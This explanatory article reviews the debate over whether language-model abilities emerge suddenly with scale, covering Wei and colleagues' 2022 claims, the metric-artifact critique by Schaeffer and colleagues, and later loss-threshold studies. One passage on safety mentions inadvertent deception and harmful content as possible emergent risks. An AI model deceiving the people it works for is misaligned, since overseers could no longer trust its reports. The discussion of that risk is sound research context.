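# The dispute over sudden abilities in language models and how it settled

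## The 2022 claim that abilities appear suddenly

Emergent abilities of large language models are abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The term took on this meaning in 2022, when researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of such cases. In each, scores on a task stayed at the level of guessing as models grew, then rose steeply. The researchers said nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University replied that many of the jumps come from how people score the answers. Researchers then disputed whether the jumps are real, whether anyone can forecast them, and what "emergent" should mean.

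### Loss, scaling laws and scores

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. A token averages about 0.7 of a word in GPT-3, the OpenAI model at the centre of the early evidence, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a huge body of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to give the actual next token a higher probability. A model's size is its number of parameters, which is 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. Researchers also compare models by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

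Cross-entropy loss measures how good a model's predictions are, and lower is better. For n tokens it is L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N: L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the model's original size. Researchers call such fitted curves scaling laws. They have no agreed explanation, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question.

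A benchmark is a set of test questions and a metric, which is a rule for turning the model's outputs into a score. Scores don't necessarily move with the loss, because the loss averages over every kind of text and a single skill contributes very little to it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare this to weather, where daily values vary far more than seasonal averages.

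The metric can also discard information. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to "What is 556 plus 497?" a probability of 0.001 and a larger model gives it 0.1, but both give some wrong answer a higher probability. If each model outputs its most probable answer, both score 0, although the loss on the correct answer has dropped from 6.9 to 2.3.

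*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported a similar pattern in OpenAI's models. The loss on correct arithmetic answers improved smoothly with model size, as did the loss on questions asking who the first and second presidents of the United States were. But the answers to the president questions changed in stages. Tiny models gave the right name no significant probability, larger ones gave most of the probability to George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished between the two.

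### Three-digit addition

Ganguli and colleagues, all at the AI company Anthropic, argued in a February 2022 paper that the overall loss of large models is predictable but specific abilities can appear abruptly. Their leading example was addition in GPT-3, using numbers from the 2020 GPT-3 paper. Each task in that paper's test had 2,000 random problems. The model's input included a few solved examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly.

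On three-digit addition, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. Memorised sums do not explain these results, because OpenAI's researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems in the training data, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake typical of calculation.

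Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters should lower the loss by about 18%. The addition score rose tenfold over the same range. But GPT-3 came in eight sizes, with none between 13 and 175 billion, so the data cannot show whether the score jumped at some point in that gap or climbed steadily across it.

Ganguli and colleagues gave two further examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing yields 25%, DeepMind's model Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The second example is weaker. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem stayed flat over a wide range of sizes, then rose from 6% to 13% as size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. That is a marked increase, but it hardly shows a new ability appearing.

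These figures are out of date, as are all the model results from 2020 to 2022 below. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The old thresholds reflect how people trained models around 2020, not how large a network must be to add.

### The definition and its examples

In June 2022, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. Most later writers start from this definition. Wei, Tay and colleagues took the idea that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, reports that the 2022 paper has more than 5,500 citations.

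On a graph of score against training compute, the score for an emergent ability stays near random until compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above random. Wei and colleagues called this a phase transition. They plotted eight such tasks across five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. All eight used few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few solved examples (sometimes only one) and the model gets no further training.

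Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it brought no benefit, or did harm, in models below a certain size. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The table gives some of the thresholds they list.

| Ability or technique | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
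| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers to questions) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (telling word senses apart) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chain-of-thought on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Written-out working ("scratchpad") for 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

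The last row has a threshold of only 40 million parameters, so "larger" in the definition means only larger than the models that fail. Thresholds also differ between model families. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to succeed at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, possibly because of better training data. Wei and colleagues rightly concluded from this that an ability's threshold is not fixed.

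"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also considered whether the metric was responsible for the jumps. On six emergent tasks, cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose scores were near random. But three tasks in which the model writes out its answer still showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit, and so did multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get a long answer exactly right. The paper concluded that the metric was at best an incomplete explanation. The Stanford critics later made a much stronger case that the metric was responsible.

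### BIG-Bench and the list of 137

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from one collection of tests, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-Bench. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers put together its 204 tasks. The tasks range from arithmetic and unscrambling words to proverbs and logic puzzles. The BIG-Bench researchers had themselves noticed that some scores stayed near zero and then jumped, and called this "breakthrough" behaviour.

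Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They listed 67 as emergent, 58 as smoothly improving and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these categories, often because scores were noisy or did not vary consistently with model size. Two of the researchers had to agree on every task marked emergent, and the team acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of judgement. No type of task clearly stood out. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, which surprised the researchers because addition was among the earliest examples of emergence.

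The figure of 137 emergent abilities, often cited alongside the paper, comes from a blog post by its first author, Wei. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from other papers and 12 prompting or training techniques. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), credits the list to the paper itself. The figure is generous as a count of separate discoveries, because the MMLU entries are subjects within a single exam, and 44 of the 51 are listed because Chinchilla passed the threshold at 70 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. The comparison included no Chinchilla model between those sizes.

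### Sharpness and unpredictability

Proponents of the 2022 claim usually said that abilities appear both sharply and unpredictably as models get larger. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a post for Google's research blog, call a task emergent when performance "unpredictably surges" at a particular scale. This means that the score goes from nothing to something over a short range of model sizes, and that an observer could not have predicted the rise beforehand. Berti and colleagues also identify unpredictability and the size of the increase as what this definition added to older ideas of emergence.

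Suddenness and unpredictability can occur separately. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. A language model's score might rise gradually, but start rising at a model size nobody expected.

How sudden an ability looks depends on where one puts the start of the rise. The table in the 2022 paper lists three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where the score was 8%. But in their blog post, Wei and Tay describe multi-digit addition in GPT-3 as flat up to 13 billion parameters and jumping after that. The definition doesn't settle whether a model that gets 8% of sums right can add, because it treats an ability as either present or absent, while scores vary by degree.

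Wei and colleagues argued that the rise was unpredictable mainly because, if all the smaller models score at chance, extending the trend in their scores predicts that larger models will too. That is correct, but it only rules out forecasting by extrapolating the score itself. Some other quantity measured on small models might still predict the rise. Wei and colleagues tried the loss, but could not use it to identify the scale at which performance on a task would rise sharply.

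Most of the evidence for the 2022 claim consists of curves drawn after the results were known, not forecasts that proved wrong. The Word in Context benchmark comes closest to a failed forecast. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different architecture at a comparable size. Google then scaled PaLM, a model of the same general design, to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance.

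### Why the claim worried people concerned with safety

Developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it and its smaller predecessors. If abilities can be absent at one size and present at the next, finding no dangerous abilities in today's model is little evidence that the next model will have none. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that, although their own examples were harmless, harmful abilities might appear in the same way and be hard to anticipate. Wei and colleagues included a section on "emergent risks", among them inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss risks from advanced AI, the post *emergent abilities of large language models linkpost* connected Wei and colleagues' paper to an older argument over "hard takeoff", the idea that an AI system will one day suddenly cross a threshold into general intelligence.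 The poster had argued against that idea and did not think the paper resolved the matter, but took it as strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps.

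## How the choice of metric can create a jump

### Falling losses behind flat scores

Researchers suspected from the start that scoring might produce some of the jumps. When the BIG-Bench team described "breakthrough" behaviour in 2022, it also measured the log-probability that models gave to the correct answers. Wei wrote in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that this log-probability improved smoothly as models grew.

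Wei and colleagues had compared the loss with the score on six tasks, using Google's LaMDA models, and all six fit this pattern. When unscrambling words, for example, models with up to about 27 billion parameters got nearly every answer wrong, but their loss still improved as they got larger.

On the three tasks in which the model writes out its answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where the score took off. On the other three, which were multiple choice, the loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models assigned extremely low probabilities less often. The losses on right and wrong options diverged only around the size where accuracy rose. So part of the smooth improvement on these tasks came from models becoming less overconfident, which doesn't help them pick the right option.

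Wei and colleagues also noted that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small improvements look like a single sudden one, but they didn't develop the idea.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, credited the BIG-Bench team with the idea and turned it into a mathematical model that makes testable predictions. The model starts from the loss. Suppose that the loss per token on a task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

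L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. The power law is only an illustration, and the argument works for any loss that falls smoothly. If p is the probability that a model gives to the correct token, the loss on that token is −log p. Rearranging gives

p = e^(−L(N))

so p rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls towards 0.

Now suppose that the correct answer has n tokens and the metric is exact match. If the model gets each token right with the same probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is

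exact match ≈ pⁿ = e^(−n·L(N))

Token edit distance is a more forgiving metric. It counts the tokens that someone would have to replace, insert or delete to turn the model's output into the correct answer. Ignoring insertions and deletions, it equals the number of wrong tokens, which on average is

edit distance ≈ n(1 − p)

Edit distance changes linearly with p, while exact-match accuracy is p to the nth power. The table shows the effect for a five-token answer.

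| Probability of each correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by the same amount and the model makes one fewer error, but exact match gains 14 percentage points between the first two rows and 42 between the last two. At lower values of p, exact match barely changes. A model that improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.3 gets two more of every ten tokens right, but its exact-match score is still only 0.2%.

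The formula also predicts when the score will rise. Exact match stays close to zero until the loss per token approaches 1/n, where the score is 37%. For a five-token answer, the score is only 2% at a loss of 0.8 but reaches 37% at a loss of 0.2. Longer answers need a lower loss and therefore a larger model, which would explain why GPT-3 needed more parameters for sums with four or five digits than for sums with three.

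Others had tried to explain emergent abilities by putting breaks into the scaling law itself. With this derivation, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an unbroken law can produce the same jumps, though they accepted that each explanation might hold for different abilities. Later accounts are sometimes imprecise about the mathematics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes token-level probability as following a power law, but in this model only the loss does.

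### Three-digit addition, one digit at a time

The same reasoning applies to the best-known example of a jump. If GPT-3 has to get three digits right and is equally likely to get each one right, the cube root of its score is its accuracy per digit. The scores here are the ones Ganguli and colleagues used.

| GPT-3 model size | Score on three-digit addition | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
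| Below 6 billion | Below 1% | Below 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The jump mostly disappears in the accuracy per digit, which fits steady growth with the logarithm of model size. A straight line through the two larger models rises 44 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Extended down to 2.7 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3 model below 6 billion, the line gives 13% accuracy per digit. At that accuracy, the model would get 0.2% of sums right, which agrees with a score below 1%.

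The cube root is an approximation because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* drew both numbers from 0 to 999, so about half the sums have four digits. The fourth root gives 32%, 53% and 95%, which is much the same pattern. GPT-3 can also read and write several digits as a single token. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM did better than older models on some tasks partly because it splits numbers into separate digits.

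A more basic limitation is that taking a root flattens any curve of this shape, so the calculation shows only that GPT-3's scores are compatible with gradual improvement in each digit. Finding out whether the digits did improve gradually requires looking at the model's answers.

### What happens when errors cluster

The derivation assumes that a model's chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on whether it gets the others right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this is false but defended it as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves. When a model adds two numbers, for example, a weakness in carrying can cause errors in several columns of the same sum, while some sums need no carrying at all.

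Clustered errors weaken the effect. In the five-token example, with an average per-token accuracy of 0.7, exact match is 17% if every question is equally hard. If instead the model gets every token right on half the questions and has a 0.4 chance of getting each token right on the other half, the average accuracy is still 0.7 and the expected number of wrong tokens is still 1.5, but exact match is about 50%.

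When a model's errors are concentrated in certain questions, its exact-match score is close to the share of questions it has mastered. If that share rises suddenly, errors compounding over the length of an answer can't be the reason. The compounding explanation therefore works best for tasks where mistakes are scattered across all the questions. Researchers can check whether a task fits this pattern by measuring how quickly scores fall as answers get longer.

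### Thresholds in multiple-choice tests

Compounding doesn't apply when the model chooses among given options, and Wei and colleagues had pointed to such tasks as evidence against blaming the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also distorts progress, because it imposes a threshold. The model scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

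Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. Their accuracy scores are 0, 0 and 1, even though the probability rises by only 0.02 between the last two models, because it has to pass 0.5 for the answer to count as correct. The Brier score has no such threshold. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. Here it falls from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24.

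But a test has many questions, and each can cross the threshold at a different model size. The total score jumps only if many questions cross within a narrow range of sizes; otherwise it climbs gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as the probability that some underlying quantity exceeds a threshold. A smooth change in that quantity can then produce a steep curve, but how steep depends on how much the questions vary.

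Variation between questions can also create a jump. Zhao considers a test that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose models get worse at the easy half as they grow, from 60% to 50%, while they improve on the hard half from 20% to 30%. The overall score stays at 40%. If scores on the easy questions then stop falling, the overall score starts to rise, and it looks as though the models have only just begun to learn. Zhao recommends splitting scores by difficulty before claiming that an ability has emerged.

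### Small test sets and few model sizes

Low exact-match scores are also hard to measure. A test can't show a difference smaller than one question, so Schaeffer and colleagues define its resolution as 1 divided by the number of questions. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.2 has a true score of 0.03% on five-token answers. It would get every question wrong about half the time on a test of 2,000 questions, the size of GPT-3's addition test, and 97% of the time on a test of 100. A zero on a small test therefore can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that rarely succeeds.

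Multiple-choice tests hide small gains in a different way, because guessing already earns points. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, guessing averages 25%, and chance typically moves the score by about 4 points in either direction. That noise would hide a small real improvement over guessing. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined has only 32 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about 3 points.

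Testing too few models can also create an apparent jump. Wei and colleagues list only four Gopher models, and the two largest have 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. A score that rose gradually over a tenfold range between those sizes would look like one leap on a graph. But gaps between model sizes can't explain every case. LaMDA comes in 13 sizes, and above 17 million parameters each is at most about 3.4 times as large as the one before. Its arithmetic scores nevertheless stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute before rising at 68 billion parameters.

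In his 2023 post, Wei replied to the argument about sparse sampling. He accepted that the curves might look smooth if researchers had models of every size, but he argued that performance still stays flat up to some size and then starts to rise, and that researchers can't predict the rise from the flat part. He noted that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with a thousandth of its compute, while some other behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute.

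This reply gives up much of the claim that abilities appear sharply and relies on the claim that they appear unpredictably. It also assumes that scores in the flat part of the curve don't rise at all. If the compounding model is right, they are low but rising, and a large enough test would show the trend.

Other critics objected to the logarithmic horizontal axis usually used in plots of emergent abilities, on which each step multiplies the model's size. They said the curves would look smooth on an ordinary axis. Wei replotted one of the arithmetic examples on an ordinary axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defended the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers increase model sizes by multiples. PaLM's three sizes, for example, increase by a factor of about eight each time.

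The critics have a point about three-digit addition. GPT-3's score rises by about 0.7 points per billion parameters between 2.7 and 13 billion, and by about 0.4 between 13 and 175 billion, so the sharp upturn disappears on a linear axis. But Wei's defence of the logarithmic axis is sound for forecasting, because a developer planning a model ten times larger wants to know what a tenfold increase will bring.

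### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their model on GPT-3, which anyone could query through OpenAI's service. In March 2023 the service offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers gave each one two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each input. They then scored the same outputs in different ways, so any difference between the curves must come from the metric.

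Under exact match, both tasks showed the jump when the answers had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, the researchers reported smooth improvement. They also generated more test questions to measure performance more finely, and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as predicted. The geometric decline is especially useful evidence, because clustered errors would have made exact match fall more slowly.

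Berti and colleagues dispute these results in their survey because edit distance does not measure how far an answer is from the correct number. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but only one digit is wrong, so the edit distance is 1. They conclude that answers score well on edit distance if they look similar to the right one, and that the metric may be weak evidence of whether the model can reason about numbers.

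The objection is partly right. Edit distance is a reasonable way to test whether a model's outputs change suddenly with size, and it shows that they come to resemble the correct answers gradually. But this doesn't show that small models can partly add, because a model could improve its edit distance without learning any arithmetic, just by learning to reply with a four-digit number instead of a longer string.

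Berti and colleagues also object to the graph of the retest with more questions. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 10% to 100% looks the same as a rise from 1% to 10%. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy still goes from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. They argue that a jump of this size hasn't "evaporated", the word Schaeffer and colleagues used.

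A logarithmic axis is the natural way to test the compounding model, because the logarithm of exact match is −n times the loss. If the loss falls smoothly, the curve on that axis should rise smoothly. Wei had said that he couldn't plot accuracy this way because it was often exactly zero, a problem the larger test set solved. The retest shows that small models could sometimes do the sums, which contradicts the description of the ability as absent. But the logarithmic axis is suited only to testing the compounding model. For anyone who needs correct sums, most of the gain still comes with the largest model.

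With only four models, and none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, neither side can tell a smooth curve from one with a step inside that 26-fold gap, which contains most of the disputed rise. Berti and colleagues add that some of the edit-distance curves look irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues gave no error bounds or statistical tests for the match between data and model.

### Counting metrics in BIG-Bench

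Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't rescore Google's and DeepMind's largest models because neither the models nor their outputs were public. They looked at published BIG-Bench results for many combinations of task, metric and model family. They argued that the jump should appear under every reasonable metric if an ability really emerges, but only under certain metrics if the scoring creates it.

To find possible jumps, they used an emergence score that the BIG-Bench team had devised. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical difference between neighbouring model sizes:

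emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of squared differences between neighbouring sizes)

The score's sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. A model family gets a high score if it barely improves over several sizes and then improves sharply. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any evidence of emergence by this measure.

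A high score only suggests emergence, so the researchers also used the list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. In that list, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy together accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

Whether an ability counts as emergent under the emergence score depends on the cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues don't state one. Berti and colleagues take it to be 100, which they consider too strict, and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but the emergence score is only 8.5, well below 100, because the gap between the best and worst models is 85 points and the median step between models is 10.

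The score also falls short of the looser limit of 20 that Berti and colleagues propose, which suggests that the measure is at fault. It depends more on how flat the results are before the jump than on the size of the jump. To score 100, an 85-point rise would need typical steps of only 0.85 points. Results of 25.00%, 25.01%, 25.02% and 27% would score 200, although the total gain is just 2 points.

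Schaeffer and colleagues found 92% of the jumps under exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, but they don't report what share of all BIG-Bench results came from those two metrics. The 92% figure would be strong evidence if that share were 40%, but unremarkable if it were 90%. Counting how many of the 39 metrics show jumps has the same weakness, because several of them measure gender bias, which can apply to only a few tasks, and so have had little opportunity to show a jump.

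Comparing metrics on the same task avoids this problem. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that jumps under one metric tend not to appear under the others. But their premise that a real jump should appear under every reasonable metric is too strong. The overall loss falls smoothly whether or not any single skill appears suddenly, so a smooth curve counts against a jump only if its metric tracks the ability in question.

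Wei and colleagues found that scores on some tasks still jumped when they gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also had an explanation for this, which was that partial credit isn't always proportional to how much of the output is correct. BLEU, a machine translation metric, compares runs of one to four words in the output with a reference text and multiplies the results, so the score is zero if no run of four words matches. The output "hello there general" scores zero even when the reference is identical, because it has only three words.

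ROUGE-L-Sum, another metric for comparing texts, is one of the five that showed possible emergence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small increase in the error rate per token, for example from 5% to 10%, made this score fall sharply. These examples weaken the earlier objection but don't remove it, since Wei and colleagues also saw jumps under other metrics, and performance on some tasks jumps even under continuous metrics.

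Schaeffer and colleagues also suggested that some combinations of task, metric and model family would show a jump by chance. They counted roughly a million combinations, from at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, but 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000. Even that is too high, because most tasks use only a few of the metrics. With one metric per task, there would be 2,200 combinations.

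Chance could still produce some jumps among a few thousand noisy curves, but it is unlikely to explain most of them, since Wei and colleagues judged about a third of BIG-Bench tasks to be emergent. It also differs from the paper's main argument, which is that the models really do improve but the metric hides their early improvement.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

Unlike the outputs of Google's other models, LaMDA's BIG-Bench outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues picked multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump and rescored its outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. As with GPT-3, only the metric had changed, so this is direct evidence that the threshold in multiple-choice scoring can create a jump.

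However, the evidence is very narrow. According to Berti and colleagues, the comparison includes only three tasks, and one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump even under the original metric. Wei and colleagues had listed that task as emergent. The disagreement shows how much the classification of a task depends on judging curves by eye. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later reported jumps that remain under the Brier score, on other tests and with other models.

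The Brier score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. For example, a small model might guess on two-option questions but always give one option a probability of 0.95. It would be right half the time, so its average Brier score would be 0.45. A larger model that gives each option 0.5 would also have 50% accuracy, but it would have a better Brier score of 0.25.

Something like this may have happened with LaMDA. On the multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues studied, larger models gave less extreme probabilities before they got better at telling right options from wrong ones. A smooth Brier curve could then combine an early fall in overconfidence with a later rise in ability. To separate the two, researchers need to track the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options. Wei and colleagues plotted this gap for three tasks and found that it opened up around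 the model size where accuracy rose.

### Jumps made on purpose in vision networks

In the last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They tried to create jumps in image networks, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities, by choosing a suitable metric.

The researchers first trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric as the share of images that a network reconstructs with an error below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply, much like a published curve for a BIG-Bench task on the periodic table.

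They did the same with classification. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to recognise handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly, the rise became abrupt. A third experiment used an older kind of network to recognise handwritten digits, again with credit only for getting a whole set right. The compounding formula is better justified here than in arithmetic, because the images in a set are independent. A network that classifies 70% of images correctly gets all ten in a set right 3% of the time, and one that classifies 90% correctly does so 35% of the time.

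These experiments show that a metric alone can make gradual improvement look like a jump, in several kinds of network and on several tasks. They can't show that this happened in any particular language model, because the researchers chose the metrics and cutoffs to produce the effect. For language models, the direct evidence is GPT-3's rescored arithmetic and the few LaMDA tasks. It shows that exact match and multiple-choice scoring exaggerated some of the best-known jumps, but it is too limited to extend the explanation to all the tasks on Wei's list. Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that some abilities really do emerge.

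## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

If the metric creates a jump, the jump should disappear when researchers switch to a metric that changes smoothly. Several groups have reported jumps that don't disappear. Some compared models of different sizes, while others followed models through training, changed the training data, or trained the same model hundreds of times from different random starting points. The 2022 claim was about size, so a sudden change during training doesn't confirm it, although it may help explain why larger models succeed where smaller ones fail.

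### A kink in the loss

The earliest exception is IPA transliteration, one of the six tasks on which Wei and colleagues compared loss with score. In this task, a model converts text into or out of the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for speech sounds. Wei pointed out in his 2023 post that the cross-entropy loss has a large kink instead of falling steadily as models grow, and he considered the kink hard to predict.

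The derivation by Schaeffer and colleagues can't explain this kink, because it starts from a loss that falls smoothly. Gaps between model sizes are also an unlikely cause, since the LaMDA models come in closely spaced sizes. But a kink is only a change of slope, much less dramatic than an ability appearing from nothing, and this example comes from one task in one family of models. Wei described the loss as slightly smoother on another of the six tasks, which used modified arithmetic, such as adding 1 to every answer.

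The other exceptions from 2022 rest on metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which such metrics rose sharply: arithmetic, naming chemical elements, translating French into English, and IPA transliteration. They count these as discontinuities under continuous metrics, but a metric can give partial credit without being continuous. BLEU, for example, scores the finished text, so a model's growing probability of writing the right word doesn't affect the score until the word appears. The kink in the IPA loss is better evidence of a discontinuity.

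### A bend at a fixed training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on twelve benchmarks, which covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, pronouns, exams and mathematical word problems. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average loss over the training text, rather than model size.

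Plotted this way, all three models followed the same curve. A small model that had trained for longer scored about the same as a larger one with the same loss. Scores on eight benchmarks rose from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

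The researchers also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of them scored close to chance throughout on the same four benchmarks. A 6-billion-parameter model could therefore be on either side of the threshold, depending on how long it was trained.

Du and colleagues also used two continuous metrics, because multiple-choice scoring might have caused the flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval. Like accuracy, the average probability of the correct option improved only once the loss had fallen below the threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

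A model gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it ignores the question and gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25, because the squared errors add up to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model with a worse score can therefore improve towards 0.75 without learning any answers, just by becoming less confident in wrong ones. The same effect may have smoothed LaMDA's Brier curves.

The change appears under all three metrics, so the scoring of individual questions didn't create it. But performance seems to change slope rather than jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes the corresponding distinction in physics. In a first-order phase transition, a quantity jumps from one value to another, while in a second-order transition it rises continuously from zero after some threshold. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually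 climbs" once the loss is below 2.2, which fits a second-order transition. Berti and colleagues call the same improvement abrupt, which is stronger than Du and colleagues' description.

A gradual rise in scores as loss falls can also require a large increase in model size. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss by 10%, from 2.2 to 1.98, takes about four times as many parameters. The constants would differ for these models, so this is only a rough guide. A bend in the curve still makes scores hard to forecast, because a developer whose models all have losses above 2.2 sees only flat scores, even under a continuous metric.

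The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, and solving its problems takes several correct steps, so compounding errors could explain its flat stretch.

Changing the metric also does not remove a flat stretch that comes from averaging easy and hard questions together. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) found that as models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. Overall performance stayed flat until the easy questions began to improve again, then rose sharply. Du and colleagues' threshold might hide a similar pattern, since they plotted averages over whole exams.

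### The same model trained many times

Most scaling curves show one training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) varied both seed and model size in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, and found that whether a model learns a task at all can depend on the seed.

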